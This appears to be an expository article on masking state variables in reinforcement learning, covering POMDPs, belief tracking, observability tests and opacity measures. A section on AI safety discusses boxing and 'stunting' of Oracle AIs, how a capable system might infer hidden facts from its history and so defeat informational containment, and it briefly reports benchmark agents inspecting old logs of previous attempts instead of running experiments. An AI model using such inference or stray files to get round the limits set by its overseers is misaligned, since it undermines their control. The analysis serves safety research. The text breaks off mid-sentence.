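# Recovering masked state from observation histories in reinforcement learning

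## What it means to mask a variable from an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from rewards how to behave in an environment. The designer usually decides what information the agent receives from that environment, and can mask a variable by leaving it out, such as the speed of a robot's joints or the position of an object behind a wall. Researchers mask variables to test an agent's memory, and a designer may also do it to keep information from the agent.

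A masked variable still affects the environment. If the agent cannot observe a cart's speed, the cart's next position still depends on that speed. An agent that keeps track of past observations may therefore be able to infer the variable.

### States, observations and masks

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the largest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

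In an MDP, the agent receives the state itself. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), it receives an observation at each time step instead. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by adding two things to an MDP: a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability that the agent receives observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent's history is all the observations, actions and rewards it has had so far.

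A mask is a simple kind of observation function. If the state is a list of numbers (x₁, …, xₙ), the designer keeps some of them and the agent receives only those, perhaps with sensor noise. Changing a dropped number while the kept ones stay fixed does not change the probability of any observation. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the smallest case, with two states and O(s₁, o₁) = O(s₂, o₁) = 1. Both states always produce the same observation, so no single observation can separate them. With noise alone, as in Spaan's example of a sensor that is right 80% of the time, each reading shifts the odds towards one state or the other.

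This definition describes per-observation masking, which applies to each observation separately. It does not limit what a sequence of observations reveals.

### A cart with a hidden velocity

Take a cart on a straight, frictionless rail. Its state is a position p and a velocity v. Every 0.1 s a sensor reports the position with a random error of 1 cm (one standard deviation). The agent's action sets an acceleration u of at most 2 m/s² in either direction, and the motor holds it until the next reading. In metres and seconds, the dynamics are

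p′ = p + 0.1v + 0.005u
v′ = v + 0.1u.

The agent's task is to bring the cart to rest at a mark on the rail. The mask removes the cart's velocity v, so the agent observes only the position p plus the sensor error. It earns one point for every reading within 2 cm of the mark. Since the reading determines the reward, the reward gives the agent no additional information.

A single reading gives no information about v if the cart's speed and position are independent before the reading. A cart measured at 25 cm short of the mark may be standing still or moving at 1 m/s. Two readings are enough to estimate v. If the sensor reports 40 cm and then 45 cm a tenth of a second later, the cart has moved about 5 cm, so its speed is about 50 cm/s. Each reading is off by about 1 cm, so their difference is off by about 1.4 cm (the square root of 2), and dividing by 0.1 s gives an error of about 14 cm/s. This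 estimate is crude, but it distinguishes a moving cart from a standing one. When the cart coasts, taking the two readings one second apart reduces the error to 1.4 cm/s.

When the motor runs, the agent also needs its own past actions. The difference between two readings gives the average velocity over the interval, but at full power the velocity at the end of the interval differs from that average by 10 cm/s. An agent that knows u can correct for this.

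The opposite mask, which hides p and leaves v, requires more of the agent. Position is the starting position plus every displacement since, so the agent needs its starting position and the full history of velocities, and each error in a velocity reading stays in the sum. Both masks are common in research on simulated walking robots, where the tasks are called position-only and velocity-only. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that in half of these tasks the agent can recover velocity from a few past time steps, while agents that see only velocities have to add them up over their history.

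### Three agents behind the same mask

A memoryless agent chooses its action from the current observation alone, so when the cart is 25 cm short of the mark, it takes the same action whatever the cart's velocity. If the cart is standing still, the right action is a push towards the mark. If the cart is approaching at 1 m/s, the agent must brake fully, because stopping at 2 m/s² takes exactly 25 cm. Any single action is therefore wrong in at least one of these cases. A force that depends only on position acts like a spring, so a moving cart swings back and forth through the mark and never settles. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot with the same problem in an office building, where it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. They note that some randomness helps, since the robot will at least sometimes do the right thing and is less likely to get stuck in a loop.

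Spaan works through an example from a 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues in which the loss can be calculated exactly. The environment has two actions and two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and gives a reward of −r. The action that gives r is different in each state.

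| Agent | Discounted total | With r = 1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the state | r/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Remembers its last action, worst case | γr/(1 − γ) − r | 8 |
| Memoryless, picks at random | 0 | 0 |
| Memoryless, always the same action, best case | r − γr/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The agent with memory alternates between the two actions. At worst, its first action is wrong and it earns r at every step after that, so the mask reduces its return by at most 2r for any discount factor γ. The memoryless agents keep losing reward, and their total loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

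A memory agent acts on a stored summary of its history, which it updates at each step from the old summary, its latest action and the new observation. The simplest summary is a fixed window of recent observations. In Atari video games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, a single frame does not show which way things are moving, so researchers usually treat four stacked frames as the full state. Other agents learn what to store, often with a recurrent network, a neural network that feeds its own activity back in as input at the next step. Such an agent is not given the equations of the cart, so it has to learn through training that the difference between readings is worth keeping.

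*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives a sufficient condition for an agent to act as well from a summary of its history as from the whole history. For any action, the summary must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as accurately as the whole history does. A fixed window of recent readings often fails this condition. On the cart, the last two readings leave the velocity uncertain by 14 cm/s, and older readings would reduce that uncertainty.

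Training may also fail to find a good summary of the history even when one exists. In *From Tokens to Latent States* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated mazes that the agents could only partly see. The agent with recurrent memory learned more slowly than a standard agent without memory, and it was still worse at the end of the training budget. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting the network to long sequences of images. A poor score from a memory agent is therefore weak evidence that a mask has removed information from the history.

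The third agent is a planner with a model that gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another and of each state producing each observation. From the model and its history, the agent can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each possible state. On the cart, a belief is a distribution over positions and velocities, which might put the velocity at about 50 cm/s, give or take 14. Kaelbling and colleagues show how a belief changes using a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal. The other three look alike, and the robot is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are now 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It tries east again and still does not see the goal, so the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. After receiving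 the same seemingly uninformative observation twice, the robot is fairly confident that it is at the eastern end.

To plan, the agent needs only its current belief, because the past affects the future only through the present state. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan gives the same probabilities of future observations and rewards after either history, so the same plan is best after both. The agent can therefore discard the history and keep only the belief, which it can update using its action and the new observation.

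An agent needs to represent its uncertainty about the state, because a single best guess gives it no reason to gather information. For example, an agent that is probably in one place but may well be in another might do best to stop and look for a landmark. Kaelbling and colleagues treat such actions like any others, weighing them by the information they provide as well as the reward they bring.

A planner with a good enough model can sometimes do without observations. Sinha and Mahajan describe a row of numbered cells in which one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one cell to the right, while the other gives a reward of −1 and returns it to cell 1. Which action is the good one varies from cell to cell, and the agent sees only the cell's colour, which many cells share. Because the agent starts in cell 1 and nothing is random, a planner can track its position by counting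 its own moves, and it would do just as well if the colours were masked too. With γ = 0.9, it earns the maximum return of 10, while the best fixed rule from colours to actions earns about 4.

All of this depends on the model being right. A planner with a wrong model still produces a belief, possibly a confident one, but that belief is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

### Origins

The planner came several decades earlier. Spaan traces the idea of summarising the past in a belief to Stratonovich (1960), Dynkin (1965) and Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) gave an algorithm for finding the best policy when a limited number of decisions remain. Its example was machine maintenance, where the operator sees outputs only loosely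 related to the machine's internal condition.

This work belonged to control theory and operations research. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, brought it into artificial intelligence, found the existing algorithms very inefficient and proposed a faster one. Their 1998 paper became the standard reference. It acknowledged the limits of exact planning, which was then impractical beyond roughly fifteen states and fifteen observations. It also left open where the agent's model would come from.

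An agent with learned memory doesn't need a model. Recurrent networks were used in reinforcement learning in the 1990s, but they had trouble connecting an observation with a much later decision. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used a network designed to hold information for long periods. One test, similar to the cart on the rail, was to balance a pole on a moving cart with the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity masked. Bakker made it harder by swapping the left and right pushes in some episodes and showing the agent which version it was in only during the first second. In 2 of 10 runs the agent learned to balance the pole indefinitely, after an average of 6.25 million time steps of training. In the other eight it balanced the pole for hundreds or thousands of steps at a time. Bakker also saw a possible advantage in not using a model, because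 the agent may then recover hidden state only as far as this increases its reward. That would also make a mask harder to judge, since an agent that ignores a masked variable in one task might recover it in another where doing so increases its reward.

### The price of a mask

The natural measure of a mask's effect is the memory gap, the difference in performance between otherwise similar agents given less and more state information. The agents must be otherwise similar because other differences can also affect performance. Tao and colleagues compared recurrent agents given masked state with memoryless agents given the full state on a set of simulated robots. The masked agents did better more often than not, including on the position-only versions of two robots called Ant and Walker. It is more plausible that other differences between the agents, such as how well their networks learn, outweighed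 the missing information than that hiding velocity helped.

A single figure for how much a mask reduces performance is of little use without specifying the agent. The loss can differ between an agent without memory, an agent that must learn what to remember, and a planner that already knows the dynamics.

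## Stating what the mask must hide, and from whom

A designer who says that a mask hides the cart's velocity could mean that no single observation reveals it, or that nothing the agent ever receives reveals it. The mask on the cart meets only the first, weaker standard. Anyone who designs or judges a mask therefore has to decide which standard it must meet, and against which agent.

### One observation or the whole history

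Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. If a variable M takes the value m with probability p(m), its entropy in bits is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m).

The entropy of a variable is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find its value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a variable with 16 equally likely values has 4 bits, and a known value has 0. The conditional entropy H(M | Y) is the average uncertainty about M that remains for someone who knows Y.

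Write Mₜ for the masked variable at time t, and Oₜ, Aₜ and Rₜ for the observation, action and reward. The measure of per-observation secrecy is

H(Mₜ | Oₜ),

and the measure of history-level secrecy is

H(Mₜ | O₀, …, Oₜ, A₀, …, Aₜ₋₁, R₁, …, Rₜ).

The history-level entropy is never larger than H(Mₜ | Oₜ), since extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, and it can be much smaller. Suppose an object moves around a ring of four cells, one cell per step, always in the same direction. A fair coin determines the direction, and the object is equally likely to start in any cell. The agent observes which cell the object is in, and the mask removes the direction. Whichever way the object moves, it is equally likely to be in any of the four cells at every step. A single observation therefore gives no information about direction, and H(Mₜ | Oₜ) is 1 bit, the maximum for a variable with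 two values. Two consecutive observations reveal the direction. If the cells are numbered clockwise, a move from cell 1 to cell 2 is clockwise, and a move from cell 1 to cell 4 is anticlockwise. The history-level entropy is therefore 0 from the second observation onwards.

On a ring of two cells, both directions lead to the other cell, so the agent sees the same alternation either way and the history-level entropy stays at 1 bit forever. It also stays at 1 bit on the ring of four if the camera takes a picture only every second step, because two steps in either direction lead to the opposite cell. The masking rule is the same in all these cases, but whether it hides the direction depends on how the object moves and when the agent sees it.

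The history-level definition should include actions and rewards because they can also reveal the masked state. Suppose the agent has a lever that reverses the object's motion for one step, and it decides whether to pull the lever at each step by a fair coin toss. The object then moves clockwise half the time whatever its own direction, so the observations alone reveal nothing about that direction. But an agent that remembers whether it pulled the lever can work out the direction after one step. In the earlier example of two states that look identical, the first reward reveals which state the agent was in.

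### What counts as a leak

In control theory, opacity means keeping a fact about a system secret from someone who observes it. Under the older, qualitative definition, a system is opaque if the observer can never be certain of the secret. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) shows why this definition is too weak. In its example, two runs of a system produce the same observations. The run that passes through the secret state has probability 0.99, and the other has probability 0.01. The observer cannot be certain which run occurred but will guess correctly 99% of the time, and the remaining entropy is only 0.08 bits.

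Shi and colleagues instead measure opacity by the conditional entropy of the secret given the whole sequence of observations. They justify this with Fano's inequality, which connects entropy to the probability P of a wrong guess. For a secret with n possible values,

P ≥ (H(M | Y) − 1) / log₂(n − 1).

If an object is in one of 16 cells and 3 of the original 4 bits of uncertainty remain, any guesser will be wrong at least 51% of the time. This bound is loose. With all 4 bits remaining, it gives an error rate of at least 77%, while the true rate is 94%. The formula can't be used for a secret with two values, because it would divide by log₂(1), which is 0. In that case the entropy of the guesser's error must be at least H(M | Y), so if half a bit of uncertainty remains, at least 11% of guesses will be wrong.

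The entropy that remains after the agent's observations shows how much leaked only when compared with the entropy before them. *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires the observer's final uncertainty to be close to what it was at the start. The leakage is the mutual information between M and the history, H(M) − H(M | history). If 99% of objects go clockwise, the entropy of the direction is 0.08 bits before the agent sees anything, and a mask that leaves it at 0.08 bits has leaked nothing.

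These figures are averages, which can conceal bad cases. If the history fully reveals the direction in one run out of ten and reveals nothing in the others, 0.9 bits remain on average. A designer who cannot accept even one such run needs a worst-case rule, such as a limit on how probable any value may become after any history.

The designer must also specify which fact is secret and at what time. Shi and colleagues define the secret as whether the state belongs to a chosen set. On the cart, that could be whether the speed is above 50 cm/s, which is easier to find out than the exact speed. They treat hiding the system's last state and hiding its initial state as separate problems. On average, more observations never increase uncertainty about a fixed fact such as the initial state, but uncertainty about the current state can rise again when an object moves out of sight. Later observations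 can also reveal an earlier value, so a designer who wants to hide where an object was at step 5 has to consider everything the agent will receive up to the end of the run.

Entropy also treats both answers to a yes-or-no question alike. If an observer is sure whether the system visited the secret state, that counts as a leak even when the answer is no. If only a visit is sensitive, this standard is stricter than necessary.

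Velocity is continuous, so no finite number of noisy readings determines it exactly, and the designer has to choose a tolerance. On the coasting cart, taking the two readings a second apart made the velocity estimate ten times more precise, a gain of about 3.3 bits. An agent that only needs to know whether the cart is moving has little use for the extra precision.

### Recoverable, recovered and used

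A variable is recoverable if its history-level entropy is low enough for the purpose at hand. Recoverability depends on the environment, the mask and how actions are chosen, and a designer can establish it without training an agent.

An agent has recovered the variable if the summary it stores contains the information. Call the summary Cₜ. Because the agent computes Cₜ from its history,

H(Mₜ | Cₜ) ≥ H(Mₜ | history).

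The agent can lose information when it summarises its observations, but it cannot create any. If the masked variable can be recovered from the summary, this proves that it was recoverable from the observations. Failure to recover it proves little, as with the maze agents described earlier, because the agent may have lost the information when summarising.

An agent uses the variable if its actions depend on it. An agent that must press a button whenever the object is in cell 1 doesn't need the direction, though it might store it anyway, but an agent that must intercept the object by reaching its next cell first needs the direction every time. To test for use, a researcher can give the agent two histories that end in the same observation, one in which the object went from cell 1 to cell 2 and one in which it went from cell 3 to cell 2. If the agent's next action differs between them, it is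 using what it remembers about the direction. A high score is evidence of use only if an agent that ignored the direction could not have earned it. In the interception task, an agent that ignores the direction succeeds half the time.

These differences matter when a mask is meant for safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so might close its eyes. One of their suggestions is "adversarial blinding", which means training the agent so that it cannot understand some part of its environment, such as how its reward is generated, or at least penalising any mutual information with it. Another is "variable indifference", where the agent does not try to optimise certain variables, whatever it knows about them. Removing a variable from each observation does not guarantee that the agent cannot recover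 it, which is the aim of blinding, or that the agent will not try to optimise it, which is the aim of indifference. Amodei and colleagues also warn that indifference has to apply to the variable people care about, not to a partly observed version of it.

### Describing the agent

The history-level definition assumes an agent that remembers everything and knows all the relevant probabilities. Claims that a mask works often depend on how real agents fall short of this. The table shows how uncertainty about the object's direction on the ring of four cells varies by agent.

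| Agent | Uncertainty left about the direction |
|---|---|
| Remembers past cells and knows that the object moves one cell per step | 0 bits |
| Remembers nothing | 1 bit |
| Remembers past cells, but thinks one and three cells per step equally likely | 1 bit |
| Remembers past cells, but the camera is equally likely to show a mirror image | 1 bit |
| Has the same camera, but can push the object clockwise and watch what happens | 0 bits |
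| Remembers nothing, but knows that nine in ten objects go clockwise | 0.47 bits |

The designer should state how many steps the agent can remember and whether its memory survives the end of an episode. On the coasting cart, an agent that remembers eleven readings spread over one second can reduce the error in its velocity estimate from 14 cm/s to about 1 cm/s. A mask that is adequate against an agent with a short memory may therefore fail if that memory is extended.

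**Knowledge of the dynamics.** On the ring, moving three cells anticlockwise leads to the same place as moving one cell clockwise, so an agent that does not know the object's speed cannot determine its direction. The observer in Shi and colleagues' work knows the dynamics, the starting-state probabilities and even the policy of the agent it is watching, which makes it hard to design a mask against. A learning agent may start with none of this knowledge and acquire it during training, so the mask's designer should also state how much experience the agent will have.

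What an agent can infer from a masked observation depends on what it knows about the mask. If a mask replaces the velocity with zero, an agent that does not know about the mask may conclude that the cart is standing still, while one that does will ignore the zero and look for the velocity elsewhere. With the mirrored camera, the agent does not know how the image relates to the ring, so watching the object for longer does not help.

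**Freedom to act.** An agent that can push the object in a known direction can learn whether the image is mirrored, then reinterpret everything it saw before. The description should cover the agent's intended actions and every file and tool within its reach. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tested AI agents on a benchmark that required them to work out the rules of a hidden simulator through experiments. In early runs, where old logs or shared working directories were visible, agents sometimes tried to inspect previous attempts instead. The logs were useful evidence about the rules, and were part of those agents' observation history.

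An agent may know something about the masked variable Mₜ before its first observation. If K is this prior knowledge, the agent's remaining uncertainty about Mₜ is H(Mₜ | history, K). A mask cannot hide a fact that the agent already learned in training, which is a particular problem with language models.

### Restricting what an AI can know

People who study the risks of advanced AI have debated the same problem on a much larger scale, asking whether limiting what a very capable system knows would make it safer. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

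A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, compares several ways of restricting the information that flows into and out of such a system. Its first choice is to limit the output, for example to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and its second is to reset the system after each run, which cuts its history short. Limiting the input, the equivalent of a mask, ranks last because the system could deduce a great deal from any question and its operators could not tell how much they were giving away. To know that, they would need the shortest description of the data, which no algorithm can compute in general and which a superintelligence would approximate better than they could.

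*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of control methods. The list includes "boxing", which covers informational containment and limits on sensors, and "stunting", which means running the AI on inferior hardware or with inferior data. Limiting the sensors changes what the history contains, and inferior data reduce the prior knowledge K. Inferior hardware changes neither the history nor K. A slower system may fail to recover a variable, but the variable is still recoverable, and the protection ends when someone upgrades the hardware.

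*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes the best-known argument that such limits would fail. It is a short story about a human civilisation with an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second, and after about a month and a half people have received a grid of 4,194,304 bits. From this grid alone, researchers develop the theory that it is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. Later grids confirm the theory and let them work out how the objects move. Yudkowsky argues that people badly underestimate how much a reasoner could infer from little data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

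Yudkowsky accepts that, in theory, one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Even within this limit, thirty bits are enough to single out one of a billion hypotheses if each bit halves the number remaining. He also accepts that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. For a mask to hide a quantity, the history as a whole must have no correlation with it. On the ring of four cells, each observation alone is unrelated to the direction, but two together determine it.

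A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames of the apple do not contain the evidence needed. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The frames show the apple's downward acceleration but not its cause. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. A twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty. The reply's pictures of an apple and some grass turned out to be computer-generated, made by software that included neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

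Bayes' rule makes the disagreement easier to locate. For two possible laws of physics,

odds after the frames = odds before × P(frames | law 1) / P(frames | law 2).

If both laws give the frames the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A reasoner might still rank general relativity highly because it considers the theory simple, but that ranking would come from its prior beliefs, not from the frames. Yudkowsky's claim that the reasoner would be considering the theory could therefore be true, but the stronger claim that the frames would establish it is false. For the purpose of judging a mask, an agent that merely has the right answer among its hypotheses has not recovered the variable.

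titotal is right about the narrow question of what a fixed set of observations can reveal. Greater intelligence can bring H(Mₜ | Cₜ) closer to H(Mₜ | history), but never below it. No reasoner could find the direction of the object on the ring of two cells by watching it. Yudkowsky's warning still applies to masks like the one on the cart, where the history contains the information and a designer might wrongly count on the agent to miss it. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) similarly calls safety measures unsatisfactory in the long term if they depend on a system's ignorance of a "discoverable fact". This objection does not apply to a fact that the history does not contain and that the agent cannot bring into it.

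An agent that can act may be able to add the missing evidence to its history. Titotal points out that Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, using a 160 kg ball, a sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. An agent with enough freedom could set up such an experiment, which would not happen by accident in front of a webcam. Titotal also concedes that a real advanced AI would be far less constrained than one that sees only a few frames.

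Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Their proof uses a program that runs some other computation and does harm only if that computation finishes. A perfect harm detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The theorem doesn't show that masks must fail too, although the paper's title might suggest it. A mask limits what the history contains, and that limit is the same for every program that reads the history, so no one has to analyse the program.

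The remaining difficulty is finding out how much the history contains. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that operators cannot know what they are giving away, except in "certain closed situations." A simulator with known rules can be one. If it is small enough, the designer can list every possible history and calculate the entropy exactly, as on the ring. The designer cannot do this for a question typed by a person, because nobody can list everything that might have influenced its wording.

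## Checking whether the history determines the masked variable

A designer can list every history of the object on the ring, but not of the cart, because the cart's position and velocity vary continuously. Anyone who knows the cart's equations can still work out what can be inferred from its history, using a short calculation that needs no trained agent. Control engineers call a system observable if its outputs over a finite time, together with the known actions, determine its initial state. The equations then give every later state.

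### The rank test on the cart

The test applies to linear systems, in which the next state and the reading are weighted sums of the current state variables and the action. It ignores sensor noise. Write the cart's state as a column x = (p, v). Then

x′ = Ax + Bu
y = Cx,

where A has the rows [1, 0.1] and [0, 1], B is the column (0.005, 0.1), and C picks out what the mask leaves visible. The first two readings are

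y₀ = Cx₀
y₁ = CAx₀ + CBu₀.

The agent knows its action u₀, so it can subtract the last term. Each reading then gives an equation for the starting state x₀, with weights C, CA, CA² and so on. For a state with n variables, *Observability and State Estimator Design of Dynamical LTI Systems* (Taha, 2017) stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Later readings cannot raise the rank, because Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A.

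When the mask hides velocity, C = [1, 0] and CA = [1, 0.1]. Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and two readings determine the velocity:

v₀ = (y₁ − y₀ − 0.005u₀) / 0.1.

This is the earlier estimate from two readings, corrected for the motor.

When the mask hides position, C and CA are both [0, 1], so the rank is 1. Every reading depends only on the velocity, so the agent can't determine the starting position however long it watches. The course notes *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design* give the same results for a cart in continuous time, and add a sensor that reports the sum of position and velocity. On the cart here, that sensor produces the rows [1, 1] and [1, 1.1], which have rank 2, so the agent can determine both variables from two readings, though not either one from a single reading.

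A system can fail the rank test even when its readings determine the masked variable. Hogg (2025) explains in *Advanced Control Systems* that two starting states are indistinguishable exactly when the stacked matrix maps their difference to zero. When only velocity is visible, these differences have the form (d, 0), meaning the carts start in different places at the same velocity. The readings therefore determine the masked variable if its entry is zero in every difference between indistinguishable states, whatever the rank. Suppose the state also includes the room's temperature, which no sensor measures and which does not affect the cart. The system is now unobservable, but position readings still determine the velocity.

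The designer also has to account for any information the agent receives that C leaves out, such as the reward. Suppose the mask hides position, but the environment still gives the agent a point whenever the cart is within 2 cm of the mark. Once the agent receives its first point, it can locate the cart to within 2 cm and then track its position by adding up velocities. The rank test does not cover this reward because it is not a weighted sum of the state variables.

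### A pendulum behind the same mask

Now suppose the agent receives the angular velocity ω of a pendulum but not its angle θ from the vertical. For small swings, gravity accelerates the pendulum back towards the bottom in proportion to the angle:

dω/dt = −(g/L)θ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pendulum's length. The angle affects how the velocity changes, whereas the cart's position had no effect on its velocity. For a pendulum about a metre long, g/L is about 10 per second squared, and over 0.1 s the free motion is approximately

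θ′ = 0.95θ + 0.098ω
ω′ = −0.98θ + 0.95ω.

With C = [0, 1], the rows are [0, 1] and [−0.98, 0.95]. The rank is 2, so two consecutive velocity readings determine the angle. If the velocity is zero at one reading and −0.098 radians per second at the next, the pendulum was 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, from the vertical at the first reading.

The two cases have the same mask and differ only in their dynamics. If a designer attached the cart to a wall with a spring, its equation of motion would have the same form as the pendulum's, and velocity readings would then reveal its position. Any change to the physics is a reason to repeat the test, because it could change the result.

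A change in timing can also hide the angle. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter on observability includes an oscillating particle sampled at regular intervals, which moves like the pendulum. The pendulum's period is about 2 s. If the agent receives the velocity only once every half period, or about every 1 s, each reading is the previous one with its sign reversed, whatever the angle. The rows of the observability matrix are [0, 1] and [0, −1], so the angle stays hidden, as the direction did on the ring when the camera took a picture every second step.

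For large swings, sin θ replaces θ and the system is no longer linear. Glad (2014), in *Dynamic Systems*, gives a more general method, which is to differentiate the output repeatedly and try to solve the resulting equations for the state. For the pendulum, the first derivative of velocity gives sin θ, which is the same at 30 degrees and at 150 degrees. The next derivative contains cos θ, which distinguishes the two angles if the pendulum is moving. A motionless pendulum has zero velocity forever whether it hangs straight down or is balanced exactly upright, so the agent cannot tell these two states apart without a push.

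Known actions don't affect the result of the test in a linear system, but they can in a nonlinear one. In Glad's example, a visible variable x₁ changes at the rate x₂u, where x₂ is hidden and u is the action. An agent that always chooses u = 0 keeps x₁ constant and learns nothing about x₂.

### Following pairs of states

In an environment with finitely many states, a designer can check whether the history determines the masked variable by tracking pairs of states that the agent might confuse. The designer starts with every pair of possible starting states that give the same observation, including each state paired with itself. At each step, the designer finds every pair of states that the two members of a current pair could reach under the same action, and keeps only the new pairs whose observations and rewards match. The history is certain to determine the masked variable at a given step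 exactly when, in every pair remaining at that step, both states have the same value of the variable.

On the ring of four cells, an object moving clockwise from cell 1 goes to cell 2, and one moving anticlockwise goes to cell 4. The agent can see the difference, so the check removes this pair of states. On the ring of two cells, both objects go to cell 2, so the check never removes the pair. With S states there are at most S² pairs, so the check is feasible even when there are far too many histories to enumerate.

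*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) works with the set of states that remain possible. It studies POMDPs in which, with probability 1, the agent eventually learns the exact current state. For two classes of these POMDPs, it gives exact algorithms for deciding whether the agent has a strategy that achieves a goal with probability 1. No algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general.

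Following pairs ignores how likely each state is, a weakness it shares with the older definition of opacity, so nearly every pair survives when the sensor is noisy. POMDP researchers have therefore looked for conditions that tolerate noise, mainly to make planning and learning feasible. Planning in a general POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), theorists have concentrated on cases where the observations contain enough information to recover or approximate the state. None of the resulting conditions is quite the same as recoverability.

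### Decoding the state from recent steps

Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, call a POMDP m-step decodable if the last m observations, and the actions between them, determine the state. In symbols, there is a function φ such that

sₜ = φ(oₜ₋ₘ₊₁, aₜ₋ₘ₊₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

for every sequence that can occur. Their example is a robot that needs several camera images to work out its velocity. The ring of four cells meets the condition with m = 2 from the second observation onwards. Strictly, the definition also requires the first observation to reveal the first state, since the agent has nothing earlier to use.

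In an m-step decodable environment, some optimal policy uses only the last m steps, and treating each window of m steps as a state turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP. But Efroni and colleagues prove that with A actions, learning some of these problems requires a number of samples proportional to Aᵐ. With four actions, that factor is 16 for m = 2 and over a million for m = 10.

In one example, a light at the start of a corridor is red or green, and its colour shows which of two doors at the far end has a reward behind it. The hundred steps between the light and the doors all look alike. When the agent reaches the doors, the whole history determines which door has the reward, but a window of the last ten steps does not, because it doesn't contain the colour.

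In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) relax the condition to allow some error. They measure the average probability that the agent's best guess at the state, given its whole history, is wrong. In their model, each observation reveals the state with probability 1 − δ and can be anything otherwise. If the state changes deterministically and δ is small, the error falls exponentially as observations accumulate. If the state is random at every step, earlier observations don't help and the error can stay near δ.

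### Weakly revealing observations

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, require much less of each observation. Let O be a matrix with one column per state, containing the probability of each observation in that state. The observations are weakly revealing if

σ_S(O) ≥ α > 0,

where S is the number of states and σ_S is the matrix's smallest singular value, the most that the matrix can shrink a vector of length 1. In plain words, any two different beliefs about the state predict different frequencies of observations, by some minimum margin. Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can then learn a nearly optimal policy from a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/α. Their algorithm still needs an impractical amount of computation.

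Their example of failure is a combination lock. At each step one action is correct, and a single wrong one puts the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The good and bad states look identical until the end, when only the good one gives a reward. An agent that does not know the combination can only try sequences, and four actions at each of nine steps give 262,144 of them. Although the lock is hard to learn, a planner that knows the rules can fully recover the state from its own actions, as in the row of coloured cells.

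A mask also fails this condition if it drops a variable that can take different values while everything visible stays the same. Two states that differ only in that variable have identical columns in O, so the smallest singular value of O is 0. Liu and colleagues give another version of the condition that can hold under a mask. It replaces the single observation with the next m observations under each possible sequence of actions. The ring of four cells passes this version with m = 2, but the ring of two cells fails it for every m.

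This version uses future observations, but an agent has only past ones. Suppose a coin is tossed at every step and the agent sees each result one step late. The next two observations reveal the current state, so the condition holds with m = 2. But the history never contains the current toss, so the agent can't use it in time.

### Observable POMDPs

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, give the word "observable" another meaning. Their condition is that for any two beliefs b and b′,

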